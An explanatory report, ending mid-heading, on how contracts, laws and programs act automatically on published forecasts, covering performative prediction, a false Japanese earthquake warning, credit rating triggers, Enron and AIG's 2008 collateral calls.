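# Automatic contractual and algorithmic responses to published forecasts

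## How a forecast can set off an action that nobody decides on

Automatic responses to forecasts are actions that a contract, law or computer program sets off when a published forecast meets a stated condition, without anyone weighing the particular case. They occur in lending, derivatives contracts, fund management, securities trading and disaster warning. In this report, the predictor is the issuer of the forecast, such as a rating agency, a risk model or a machine-learning system. The machine consumer is the clause, rule or program that acts on the forecast. These responses matter because they can change the event that the predictor was forecasting.

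Suppose a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant has a 35 per cent chance of default. The bank's software passes the estimate to a pricing rule, which adds several percentage points to the interest rate for every applicant at 30 per cent or above. The larger repayments strain the borrower and make default more likely. Some years later, the bank compares the model's estimates with actual defaults. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and point out that the model will then have underestimated the risk, because the higher interest rate added to the risk the model had measured.

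The chain has six links: a forecast is published, a machine reads it, a rule is applied, an action is taken, the action affects the event, and the forecast is scored against what happened. Any link can fail while the others hold. For example, a higher interest rate may make no difference to whether a rich borrower repays. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it cannot score the forecast.

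Three terms describe how closely an action is tied to a forecast. The trigger is the condition that sets off the action, usually a forecast crossing a threshold. Latency is the time between publication and action. The follow-through rate, r, is the share of triggering forecasts that lead to the action.

### Degrees of automation

In fully automatic cases, one program reads the forecast and another carries out the response, as when a railway's protection system cuts the power to its trains. Latency is seconds or less, and r is close to 1.

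A contract clause or legal rule fixes the response in words, just as firmly. Once a company's credit rating falls below the stated grade, the contract obliges it to hand over cash, and nobody has to judge whether the demand is sensible at that moment. The American insurer AIG faced such demands in September 2008. People still have to work out the sum and send the notice, so latency is hours or days. They can also dispute the amount or agree to a waiver, which brings r below 1.

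Next come programs that act unless a person objects in time, and then programs that only recommend. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses two hospital models of the last kind. One estimates a patient's chance of returning soon after discharge, and a high score may prompt preventive care. The other estimates the chance of death, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. In both cases a clinician stands between the score and the action, but how much that matters depends on what the clinician does. A clinician who approves 98 of every 100 recommendations gives r = 0.98, which for the arithmetic below is nearly the same as having no clinician at all. A person's formal right to refuse is therefore weak evidence about the degree of automation, and the measured follow-through rate is better evidence.

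### A model with one threshold

Let p be the published probability of some event and t the threshold at which the rule acts. Write a(p) = 1 if p is at or above t, and a(p) = 0 if it is below. The event has probability q0 without the action and q1 with it. Then, once the forecast is out,

probability of the event = q0 + r × a(p) × (q1 − q0).

Suppose that t = 0.30 and r = 1, so the action always follows. In the lending case the action does harm, and we assume that it raises the probability of default from 0.10 at the ordinary interest rate to 0.60 at the higher one. The action can also help. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them. Suppose that this help follows automatically and lowers a pupil's chance of dropping out from 0.60 to 0.10.

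| Published forecast p | Does the rule act? | Chance of default (q0 = 0.10, q1 = 0.60) | Chance of dropping out (q0 = 0.60, q1 = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.29 | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 |

For the borrower, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60 are both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate given the reaction it triggers. The predictor's choice, rather than anything in the borrower's finances, determines which one holds. For the pupil, no forecast is accurate. A forecast below 0.30 leaves the pupil without help and with a 0.60 chance of dropping out, while a forecast of 0.30 or higher brings help and cuts that chance to 0.10.

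A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Neither term implies that the forecast is accurate or inaccurate. For example, publishing a forecast of 0.35 for the borrower raises the chance of default from 0.10 to 0.60, so the forecast is self-fulfilling but still 25 percentage points too low.

The number of accurate forecasts depends on the follow-through rate, r. If the bank's rule takes effect only some of the time, a triggering forecast raises the chance of default to 0.10 + 0.50r. This reaches the threshold only when r is at least 0.4, so 0.10 is the only accurate forecast at lower rates. In the pupil's case, a triggering forecast leaves the chance of dropping out at 0.35 when r = 0.5, so a forecast of 0.35 is accurate. Some accurate forecast exists for every r up to 0.6. Low follow-through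 therefore leaves exactly one accurate forecast in both examples, while high follow-through leaves two in the bank's case and none in the pupil's.

### Performative prediction

Economists argued about this difficulty long before anyone built such programs. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast exists wherever the outcome responds to the forecast continuously (without jumps).

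Simon's argument can be shown in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, so that accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere. A threshold rule breaks the line. If the line jumps downward at the threshold, as it does for the pupil, it can pass over the diagonal without touching it, leaving no accurate forecast. An upward jump cannot rule out every accurate forecast, but it can produce a second one, as it does for the borrower.

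Randomising the forecasts partly solves the problem in the pupil's case. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor that does this can match outcomes on average, over a chosen family of tests, even when the response jumps. Using the numbers above, suppose the school's model publishes 0.29 for two pupils in five and 0.30 for the other three. The average forecast is 0.296, and the share who drop out is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30. A test that treats 0.29 and 0.30 almost alike will find almost no error. Yet 60 per cent of the pupils at 0.29 drop out, against 10 per cent of those at 0.30, so the forecasts are a poor guide to any one pupil. Perdomo also shows more generally that predictors can pass all such tests and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

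Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo and co-authors introduced a framework called performative prediction. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. The framework uses a distribution map, a function that assigns to each model the data that will arise once that model is in use, whereas standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model people train on them. Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) includes a special case in which forecasts change people's outcomes through the interventions they bring about, and the threshold model here is a small instance of that case.

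The framework has two standards that coincide in ordinary forecasting. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model would have a lower error. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is scored on the data it would itself bring about. In the borrower's case, the squared error of a forecast is the square of its distance from 1 if the borrower defaults and from 0 if not. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60 are both stable, but their average errors are 0.09 and 0.24, so only 0.10 is optimal. A bank that has been publishing 0.60 will not find this out from its own records, because 60 per cent of such borrowers default in them and a forecast of 0.10 would have had an average error of 0.49.

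No forecast is stable for the pupil, but the optimal forecast is exactly 0.30. It triggers the help, which lowers the pupil's chance of dropping out to 0.10, and its average squared error is 0.13. The best-scoring forecast therefore overstates the risk by just enough to trigger the help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call using forecasts to change outcomes "steering" and distinguish it from learning about outcomes as they stand. Both reduce a model's error, so a good score alone does not show which of them produced it.

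### Three conditions for influence

A predictor can influence its own results only if something reads the forecast and acts on it (r > 0), the action changes the event used to score the forecast (q1 ≠ q0), and the change comes before the scoring (latency is shorter than the time left until somebody checks the forecast). The influence is r × (q1 − q0), which is 0.50 for the borrower and −0.50 for the pupil.

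The timing condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a risk model forecasts tomorrow's loss on a portfolio and the forecast obliges a fund to sell, but the fund takes a week to do so. The sales may push prices down and make the model's forecasts later in the week less accurate, but they hardly change the original forecast's score.

Earthquake alerts show why speed and automation are not enough. Warnings reached millions of mobile phones during earthquakes in California, Venezuela and Japan in June 2026, according to Boone and Rodriguez's *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*. In Japan, machines also act on the warnings. Seismographs pick up the first faint tremors, and a program estimates the earthquake's location and size and how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere. The system issues a warning when it forecasts shaking of "lower 5" or above on the Japanese intensity scale,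 which runs from 0 to 7 (Xinhua, *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning*, 2026).

On 16 October 2026 this machinery acted on a false forecast. At 12:40 p.m. the Japan Meteorological Agency issued an earthquake warning for a region from Hokkaido to central Japan. The agency reported the same day, in *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), that its processing had placed the earthquake in the Kuril Islands and overestimated its magnitude at 9.9. The actual magnitude 6.9 earthquake had struck near Kamchatka about two minutes before the warning. The warning forecast shaking of up to intensity 7, but the strongest shaking instruments recorded in Japan was intensity 1.

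The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes. Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reports that this was the first retraction of a public warning since the system began. By then, Central Japan Railway's protection system had cut power to the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line out of Tokyo, between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi. The railway attributed the halt to the alert, according to FNN's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱* (2026), and trains ran again at about 1 p.m. The agency later found two faults, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect had let the magnitude and the shaking forecast be based on different epicentres, and a mistake during an update had brought distant earthquake sources into the magnitude calculation.

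The reading condition held because a program took in the forecast and stopped the trains. The condition about the event failed. The alert greatly affected passengers, but it didn't change its own accuracy, because cutting the power to a railway does nothing to the ground. So q1 equals q0, and the influence is zero even at r = 1.

A false alert went out the same way in the United States on 4 December 2025, when the ShakeAlert system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the border of California and Nevada. Notifications went out as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*, 2025). The US Geological Survey confirmed that there had been no earthquake (Phan, *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada*, 2025).

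Whether a forecast is performative depends on the outcome people score it on, as well as on what its readers do. If somebody scored the Japanese system on forecasts of train derailments, the same alert would become self-defeating, because stopping the trains would make derailment less likely.

### Which inputs are forecasts

The Japanese warning gave a magnitude of 9.9, which was a bad estimate of an earthquake that had already begun, and an intensity of 7, which was a forecast of shaking still to come. The rule for issuing warnings is based on the forecast shaking.

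The same distinction applies in finance. A credit rating forecasts default, but it is expressed as a letter grade, so a contract sets its threshold at a grade rather than a probability. Value-at-Risk (VaR) forecasts the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as on one day in a hundred. A lender's score forecasts whether a borrower will repay. Someone can later check each of these forecasts against the outcome, so each can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating in the sense above.

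Most news reports and economic statistics describe what has already happened. An unemployment figure covers a month that is over, so trading on it cannot change how many people had work that month. But trading programs process headlines and statistics with the same kind of methods they use for forecasts, and detailed trading records show how quickly and reliably prices respond, including to false reports such as the hoax tweet of 2013. These records are good evidence about reading, rules, latency and follow-through. They cannot show a forecast changing its own accuracy, because reports about the past don't predict a later outcome.

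## Contract clauses tied to credit ratings

A rating trigger is a contract clause that changes what a borrower owes when its credit rating falls below a stated grade. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the rating business. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Moody's grades the expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the average share of their money that investors lose in a default. On a $1 million bond with Moody's top grade, Aaa, the expected loss over five years is less than $16. At Baa1, seven grades lower, it is less than $6,050.

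Investors treat the three scales as roughly equivalent. Grades of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher count as investment grade, and lower grades count as speculative grade, or "junk".

A committee of 4 to 12 people votes on the credit rating, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). The agency usually publishes the result in a press release after telling the company, which can object. Only the response to the rating is automatic, because the contract already specifies the consequences of a downgrade.

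### Kinds of trigger, and how common they are

The mildest common trigger is the pricing grid, a schedule that ties a loan's interest rate to the borrower's rating. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, give the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that the Walt Disney Company took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points over a benchmark rate if it was rated A+ or A, 0.14 at A-, and 0.30 at BBB- or below. A downgrade from A to A- would therefore have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year.

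Other triggers are much harsher. In December 2001 Moody's asked nearly 1,900 American companies to list their rating triggers and the effects of each. Moody's (2002) analysed the replies from companies rated Ba1 (the highest junk grade) or better, which reported 3,681 separate effects. The table shows the main financial ones.

| Kind of trigger | What a downgrade leads to | Share of all effects |
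|---|---|---|
| Collateral | The company must provide cash, securities or a guarantee | 21.6% |
| Pricing grid | The company pays a higher interest rate or fee | 21.1% |
| Termination | A swap contract ends and the company pays what it owes on it | 8.5% |
| Default | The company loses a credit line, and creditors may demand repayment | 5.3% |
| Acceleration | The company must repay a bank loan early | 4.0% |
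| Put | Bondholders can sell their bonds back to the company | 3.0% |
| Early amortisation | Lenders stop buying the company's unpaid customer bills | 2.9% |

A single contract can contain several clauses tied to credit ratings. Some swap agreements, for example, raise the price after a first downgrade, require collateral after a second and end the swap after a third.

Triggers in different contracts can also conflict. Northern Border Partners, a pipeline company, had to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if either Moody's or S&P cut it to junk, but making that offer would have put it in default on its bank loan. Another kind of clause, the springing lien, gives one lender a claim on the company's assets after a downgrade. This leaves less for the other lenders, so the downgrade may itself cause Moody's to lower the rating of their debt by a further grade or more.

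Of the 771 companies in the survey group that replied, 675 (87.5 per cent) had at least one trigger, and they reported 2,819 triggers in total. The percentage somewhat overstates the danger, because nearly half of the 771 companies had only one or two triggers, and Moody's definition included some clauses with no explicit link to ratings, such as a lender's right to withdraw after a "material adverse change". But the count of triggers is probably too low, because some companies wrote "multiple occurrences" instead of giving a number. A separate 2004 survey, cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that 87 per cent of responding organisations with debt had at some point been required to keep a specified rating.

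Few outsiders could have known about these clauses. Companies had disclosed only 22.5 per cent of the triggers and 49 of the 794 collateral effects in their filings with the US securities regulator. Some companies learned of their own triggers only when they searched their contracts for the survey. Moody's also found frequent triggers and limited awareness in its companion survey of 345 European companies, according to The Global Treasurer's *Rating Triggers Widely Used In Europe But Overall Awareness Is Limited* (2002). An agency that doesn't know about a trigger cannot allow for it, so its forecast will be self-consistent only by chance.

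Herpfer and Maturana estimate that the market for debt with pricing grids, which tie interest to the borrower's financial health, is over $2 trillion. This includes $900 billion whose interest depends on credit ratings alone.

### The collateral rule

Collateral triggers are common in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a commodity price. A party's exposure is what it would owe if the contract ended today. The threshold is the part of that debt that the other side is willing to leave unsecured, and it shrinks as the party's rating falls. The rule is:

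amount due = max(0, exposure − threshold at the current rating) − collateral already posted.

Suppose a company's exposure is $6 million and its threshold is $4 million at AA and zero at A. The total collateral required is $2 million at AA and $6 million at A. If the company has already posted the $2 million, a downgrade from AA to A triggers a demand for another $4 million, even if no market price has moved.

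| Exposure ($ million) | Collateral required at AA | Collateral required at A | Added by the downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The downgrade can add at most $4 million, the amount by which the threshold falls, so a company that knows its contracts can work out this maximum in advance. But bad news often moves prices and ratings together. If the exposure rises from $6 million to $9 million in the week of the downgrade, the requirement goes from $2 million to $9 million.

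The clause can make the rating self-fulfilling if the company is short of cash. If the company in the example has $5 million in cash, it can meet the demand at AA but not at A, so the downgrade could cause it to default. The clause would hardly change the chance of default if the company had $50 million.

In 2008, rating triggers made the bond insurer MBIA liable for $4.5 billion of collateral and $2.9 billion of termination payments, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. That September, downgrades set off further collateral calls on AIG.

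### Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, depended on an investment-grade rating to trade and borrow. In October 2001 it announced heavy losses, and the press reported that its finance chief ran partnerships that had helped hide losses and debt. By 9 November all three major rating agencies had cut its rating to the lowest investment grade.

S&P's cut that day set off a clause in a $690 million obligation. Enron had to repay the money by 26 November unless it posted collateral, as Credit Suisse First Boston told investors in *Market Flash* (2001). The latency was therefore up to 17 days, and the response needed human action, because a trustee had to exercise the clause. S&P cut the rating without knowing about the clause, which the agencies learned of only on 19 November, from Enron's quarterly report. Their analysts told the Senate committee's staff that they had never specifically asked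 whether Enron had other triggers. Enron officials told S&P that the current management hadn't known about this one either.

All three agencies said later that by then they were keeping Enron at investment grade only because a smaller rival, Dynegy, planned to take it over. On 28 November, when the deal looked likely to fail, they cut Enron to junk, with S&P lowering it by six grades. De Rouffignac's *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* reports that the downgrade triggered $3.3 billion of payments. An analyst quoted in the Las Vegas Sun's *Downgrade could kill merger* (2001) said the downgrade ended any chance of the takeover. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

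Enron is poor evidence that rating triggers can bring down a company that would otherwise have survived. Its rating and its merger depended on each other, which resembles a self-fulfilling forecast, but the company had also overstated several years of earnings, used up its bank credit lines and struggled to sell its short-term debt. In the threshold model, q0, the chance of default without the triggers, was therefore already high. The triggers probably brought the bankruptcy forward.

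An episode in early November is better evidence of influence, because the prospect of a downgrade changed the terms of Enron's merger with Dynegy before Moody's published anything. Moody's told Enron that it was seriously considering a cut to junk because the terms made it too easy for Dynegy and the banks financing the deal, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, to walk away. Senior executives of the two banks contacted Moody's and then agreed, as did Dynegy, to change the terms. Moody's kept Enron one grade above junk.

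### More than one accurate rating

In the earlier lending example, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60 were both self-consistent because of the numbers assumed. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011; final version 2013) derives the same kind of result from the decisions of a company's owners.

In the model, the company's cash flow varies at random, and its interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners choose a level of cash flow, δ, at which they will stop paying and let the company default. The agency chooses the levels of cash flow, H, at which the company moves from one grade to the next. The ratings are accurate if the company's real probability of default always lies within the range for its grade.

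Suppose that the agency becomes stricter and raises its cut-offs. The company now has a lower rating at some levels of cash flow and pays more interest, so the owners give up sooner and δ rises. Default is then more likely at any given cash flow, which means that accurate cut-offs have to be higher still. Each side's move pushes the other in the same direction. An equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither side wants to move:

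δ* = the owners' best choice given H*, and H* = the accurate cut-offs given δ*.

There can be several such pairs. Manso calls the one with the lowest cut-offs the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the one with the highest the tough-rating-agency equilibrium. One can find the soft equilibrium by starting with the most lenient cut-offs possible, working out when the owners would default, setting accurate cut-offs for that choice, and repeating the last two steps until the cut-offs stop changing. Starting with the strictest cut-offs leads to the tough equilibrium. If both starting points lead to the same cut-offs, only one rating policy is accurate.

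Manso's numerical example has two grades and a cash flow that tends to return to a long-run average of 1. The company pays after-tax interest of 0.75 at the upper grade and 1.3 at the lower, so a downgraded company owes more interest than it earns in an average year. Three rating policies are accurate. If bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's assets, the present value of expected bankruptcy costs is close to zero under the soft policy and about 10 per cent of asset value under the tough one.

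A trigger doesn't always have this effect. Manso also analyzes a company whose cash flow changes by random percentages and has no normal level to return to. In that case, only one rating policy is accurate, whatever the interest schedule. The danger therefore depends on how a company's earnings behave as well as on its contracts.

An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the soft policy. In the lending example, the lower forecast had a smaller squared error, but Manso's agency only has to put each company in the right grade, which it does perfectly under either policy. Manso suggests that a small fee, paid by the company for as long as it survives, would lead the agency to prefer the soft policy. This is close to how the industry works, since companies pay for their own ratings.

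The contract's wording also affects which rating policy survives. If two agencies compete on accuracy and the interest rate depends on the lower of their ratings, only the tough policy survives, because either agency can impose it by moving first. If the rate depends on the higher rating, only the soft policy survives. Manso cites Wiemann's check of 50 loan contracts, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

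The model also explains what S&P called a "credit cliff", a fall in which a downgrade and its consequences reinforce each other. A small shock, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can remove the soft equilibrium. The only accurate rating left may then be several grades lower, or the company may default at once. Enron's six-grade fall would fit this account, but it would equally fit a simpler one, in which the agencies kept the rating high for the sake of the merger and cut it when the merger failed.

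### Why borrowers and lenders agree to triggers

A pricing grid raises the interest rate as the loan becomes riskier, which compensates the lender without the expense of renegotiating. A lender with that protection can charge less at the start. Lenders can also learn about a company from the clause it accepts. Manso, Bruno Strulovici and Alexei Tchistyi argued in 2010 that companies issue debt with performance-based interest because lenders cannot easily tell good borrowers from bad ones. A company that privately expects to do well can accept steep rate increases because it doesn't expect to pay them, while a company that expects trouble would find the same terms expensive.

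Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits (2006) argued that ratings can also coordinate investors. In their model, a company chooses between a safe project and a risky one. If lenders expect the risky project, they charge a high interest rate, which can make that project more attractive to the owners and so fulfil the expectation. An expectation of the safe project can also be self-fulfilling. When enough investors base their decisions on the rating, it can determine which expectation prevails and push the company towards the better project. Manso accepts that the tough equilibrium may sometimes be preferable when owners can change how the company invests, a possibility the 2011 model excludes.

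These clauses protect lenders less than they appear to, because all the lenders want to use them at the same time. Suppose a company has $10 million in cash and five creditors, each with the right to demand $4 million after a downgrade. The company could pay any one of them, but demands from all five would total $20 million and bankrupt it. Moody's warned investors in 2002 that a trigger might cause a default that hurt all creditors, including those it was meant to protect.

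The argument against triggers is therefore strongest for clauses that require a lot of cash at a single grade, and weak for most pricing grids. In Herpfer and Maturana's sample of loans, a one-grade downgrade raised the interest rate by an average of 0.137 percentage points. The median cost to the borrower was $520,000 a year, while the average loan was $914 million. Few companies that can borrow that much would default over an extra $520,000 a year.

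### What agencies do when a downgrade costs their client money

After Enron, the rating agencies had to explain how they would treat rating triggers. S&P's report of December 2001, *Playing Out the Credit-Cliff Dynamic*, said that a company's vulnerability to triggers typically did not affect its rating beforehand: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso objects that this must produce inaccurate ratings, since two otherwise identical companies with different triggers would get the same rating despite defaulting at different times. S&P reissued the report in October 2004 with a correction, accepting that ratings could reflect this vulnerability all along, though it still considered circularity a problem.

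Moody's took nearly the opposite position in 2002. For companies with the most dangerous triggers, it would assume the triggers had gone off and ask whether the company could survive. It also said it would not hold back a downgrade because of the consequences. A Fitch director said much the same, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Growing Prevalence of Ratings Triggers Won't Change How Fitch Evaluates Existing Deals* (2002).

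In the notation of the threshold model, S&P's original policy came close to publishing q0, the risk if the trigger is not activated, while Moody's test examined q1, the risk once it is activated. When both values are self-consistent, the choice of test can determine what happens to the company. Manso objects that a company can fail the Moody's test and still deserve its higher rating, because it would survive if the agency kept that rating.

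The agencies have not kept their promises to ignore the consequences of their ratings. Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, studied how Moody's, when rating companies, adjusts their figures for off-balance-sheet debt and for "soft" factors that call for judgement. These adjustments were more favourable to companies whose loan interest depended on their ratings than to other companies, including when the borrowers had suffered an economic shock. The difference was smaller near the investment-grade line and where Fitch also rated the company. Kraft attributes this to the greater risk to an agency's reputation in those cases.

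Companies that accept rating-based loans may differ from other companies to begin with, so Herpfer and Maturana follow the same borrowers over time. Because grids have uneven steps, as Disney's did, a one-grade downgrade may cost a company nothing in one year and a lot in another. The study covers 1,988 loans made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6 per cent chance of a downgrade. That chance was lower by 0.67 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, when a downgrade cost one standard deviation more (about 0.12 percentage points of interest). When Herpfer and Maturana compared only different times within the same loan, the difference was 1.43 points. Downgrades also came about 155 days later when they cost more by the same amount.

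Several tests suggest that the agencies were protecting their clients. The effect was stronger when an agency's own rating determined the interest rate, and for more profitable clients. It did not appear in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade costs the borrower nothing extra. It persisted after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles.

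Two findings count against explaining these results by Manso's benign account, in which an agency that cares about its client's survival chooses the softer of two accurate ratings. The typical cost of a downgrade was too small to have much effect on default. And among companies with the same grade, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default by a standard measure that compares a company's assets with its debts, so their ratings were probably too high. Herpfer and Maturana's evidence suggests that the agencies did feel pressure to please companies. The Senate committee's staff had supposed in 2002 that they felt little, because companies had few other places to go for a rating.

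Borrowers also respond to these contracts. *Do Firms Manage their Credit Ratings?*, a 2018 paper summarised by the American Accounting Association, found that companies whose loan pricing depended on credit ratings were more likely to manipulate their accounts than those whose pricing depended on accounting figures. The clause can distort both the information that goes into a rating and the agency's judgement of it.

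Banks seem to know that these ratings are too high. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks initially charged a margin over the benchmark rate about 6 per cent higher on loans where the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Banks were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them sooner. The funds and other investors who bought them demanded much less compensation for the inflated ratings than the banks did. S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2017 reached settlements with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to rating quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood.

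## AIG's collateral calls in September 2008

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with $1.06 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. On 16 September 2008, a day after all three major credit rating agencies downgraded it, AIG needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. Almost daily records survive of its trading partners' demands for cash, so AIG's case shows in more detail than Enron's how much damage a rating trigger can do.

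### The swaps and their thresholds

AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps. The buyer of such a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a named security stops paying. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary had sold protection on $527 billion of debt, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). The trouble came mostly from the $78 billion that covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pays investors out of a pool of debts, in this case largely mortgages, and junior investors bear the first losses. AIG insured the most senior layers and expected never to pay a claim.

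The buyers depended on AIG being able to pay years later, and AIG owed more on a swap whenever the insured CDO fell in price. Many contracts therefore had a collateral threshold, expressed as a percentage fall in the CDO's price, that shrank if AIG's credit rating fell.

McDonald and Paulson give some of the terms in December 2007. Goldman Sachs had 44 swaps covering $17.09 billion, with a threshold of 4 per cent as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA range. Société Générale had 38 swaps covering $18.64 billion. Its threshold was 8 per cent while the subsidiary was rated AA and the insured CDO was rated at least in the AA range, and the threshold fell on a set schedule as either rating fell. The Royal Bank of Scotland's four swaps had a threshold of zero, so AIG owed the bank collateral for any fall in price, whatever AIG's rating.

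AIG published an estimate of what a downgrade would cost in its August report to investors. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reproduces the figures. A cut to A+ by S&P and A1 by Moody's would allow demands for up to $13.3 billion of collateral, and a cut of one more grade would add about $1.2 billion. The same downgrades would allow either side to end certain contracts, at a cost to AIG of up to $5.4 billion. These amounts total $19.9 billion.

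### Friday to Tuesday

In July the agencies had told AIG's chief executive that they would not review its rating until it announced a new strategy, planned for 25 September. But on Friday 12 September S&P warned that it might cut the rating, then AA-, by up to three grades. That evening AIG's executives told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the parent company had $8 billion in cash. They expected to need $18.6 billion over the following week if the downgrades came, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010).

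The investment bank Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy early on Monday. That afternoon S&P lowered AIG's rating to A-, Moody's lowered it to A2 and Fitch lowered it to A. McDonald and Paulson's figures show how the collateral calls on the CDO swaps changed (in $ billion, rounded).

| Date in 2008 | Goldman Sachs's call | Société Générale's call | All calls | Posted by AIG | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
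| 30 June | 7.5 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 9.0 | 4.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Total calls rose by $8.6 billion between Friday and Monday. Société Générale's call more than doubled and made up nearly two-thirds of the increase.

McDonald and Paulson attribute the jump to the rating triggers, but the thresholds quoted above cannot explain all of it. Removing an 8 per cent threshold on $18.64 billion of swaps could add at most $1.5 billion to Société Générale's call, which rose by $5.5 billion. Removing Goldman's threshold could add at most $0.7 billion to its call, which rose by $1.1 billion. Other terms linked to ratings may account for the difference, as may lower CDO prices, because Lehman failed in the same interval. It is therefore safer to treat $8.6 billion as a rough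 upper limit on what the clauses added to these calls by Monday night.

The Congressional Oversight Panel gives a larger figure, $20 billion, for the demands triggered by the downgrades. That figure also covers AIG Financial Products' other contracts and payments for ending contracts early, and it almost matches the estimate AIG had published in August.

AIG's counterparties demanded more collateral within hours, but AIG was slower to post it. By Monday it had posted only $0.65 billion more than on Friday, although counterparties had called for an extra $8.6 billion. The follow-through rate was close to 1 if the action is the demand for collateral, but below a tenth on the first day if it is the payment. The payment rate rose only because the government supplied the money. By 30 September AIG had posted $32.8 billion on its swaps, according to a draft letter from AIG (2009) to the US securities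 regulator.

### The argument over prices

The contracts lowered the thresholds without anyone's consent. But calculating a collateral payment also required a price for each CDO, and by 2007 hardly anyone was trading them. AIG and its counterparties spent more than a year arguing about what the CDOs were worth.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010) follows the dispute from Goldman's first demand, for $1.8 billion, on 27 July 2007. Goldman cut the demand to $1.2 billion within a week, because it had based the first figure on the prices dealers would pay instead of the midpoint between their buying and selling prices. AIG handed over $450 million in August, and the two firms signed a letter recording that they still disagreed. That November, Goldman valued one CDO at 70 per cent of its face value, while Merrill Lynch valued it at 85 per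 cent and AIG, using its own model, at 99.81 per cent.

AIG paid Goldman another $1.55 billion on 23 November and asked for it back a week later, but Goldman kept the money. Société Générale, which had based a demand on Goldman's prices, dropped the demand after AIG said it would dispute the figure. At the end of 2007 Goldman held about 27 per cent of the CDO swaps by value but 89 per cent of the collateral that AIG had posted on its swaps. Differences in thresholds and in the CDOs must explain some of that gap, but Goldman's persistence probably explains much of it.

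In June 2008 the two firms agreed to use outside prices to narrow their differences, though AIG was still reserving its right to dispute the calls in August. AIG said it did not owe the $2.5 billion shortfall shown in the table for 30 June, or some of the $4.5 billion shown for 12 September, so it may have been able to pay those amounts.

Strictly speaking, only the change in the thresholds was automatic. Staff at the banks priced the CDOs and sent the demands, and staff at AIG paid or objected. Ending a contract early was also a choice, and AIG thought some counterparties would not make it because they would lose valuable protection.

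### Demands that did not come from the downgrade

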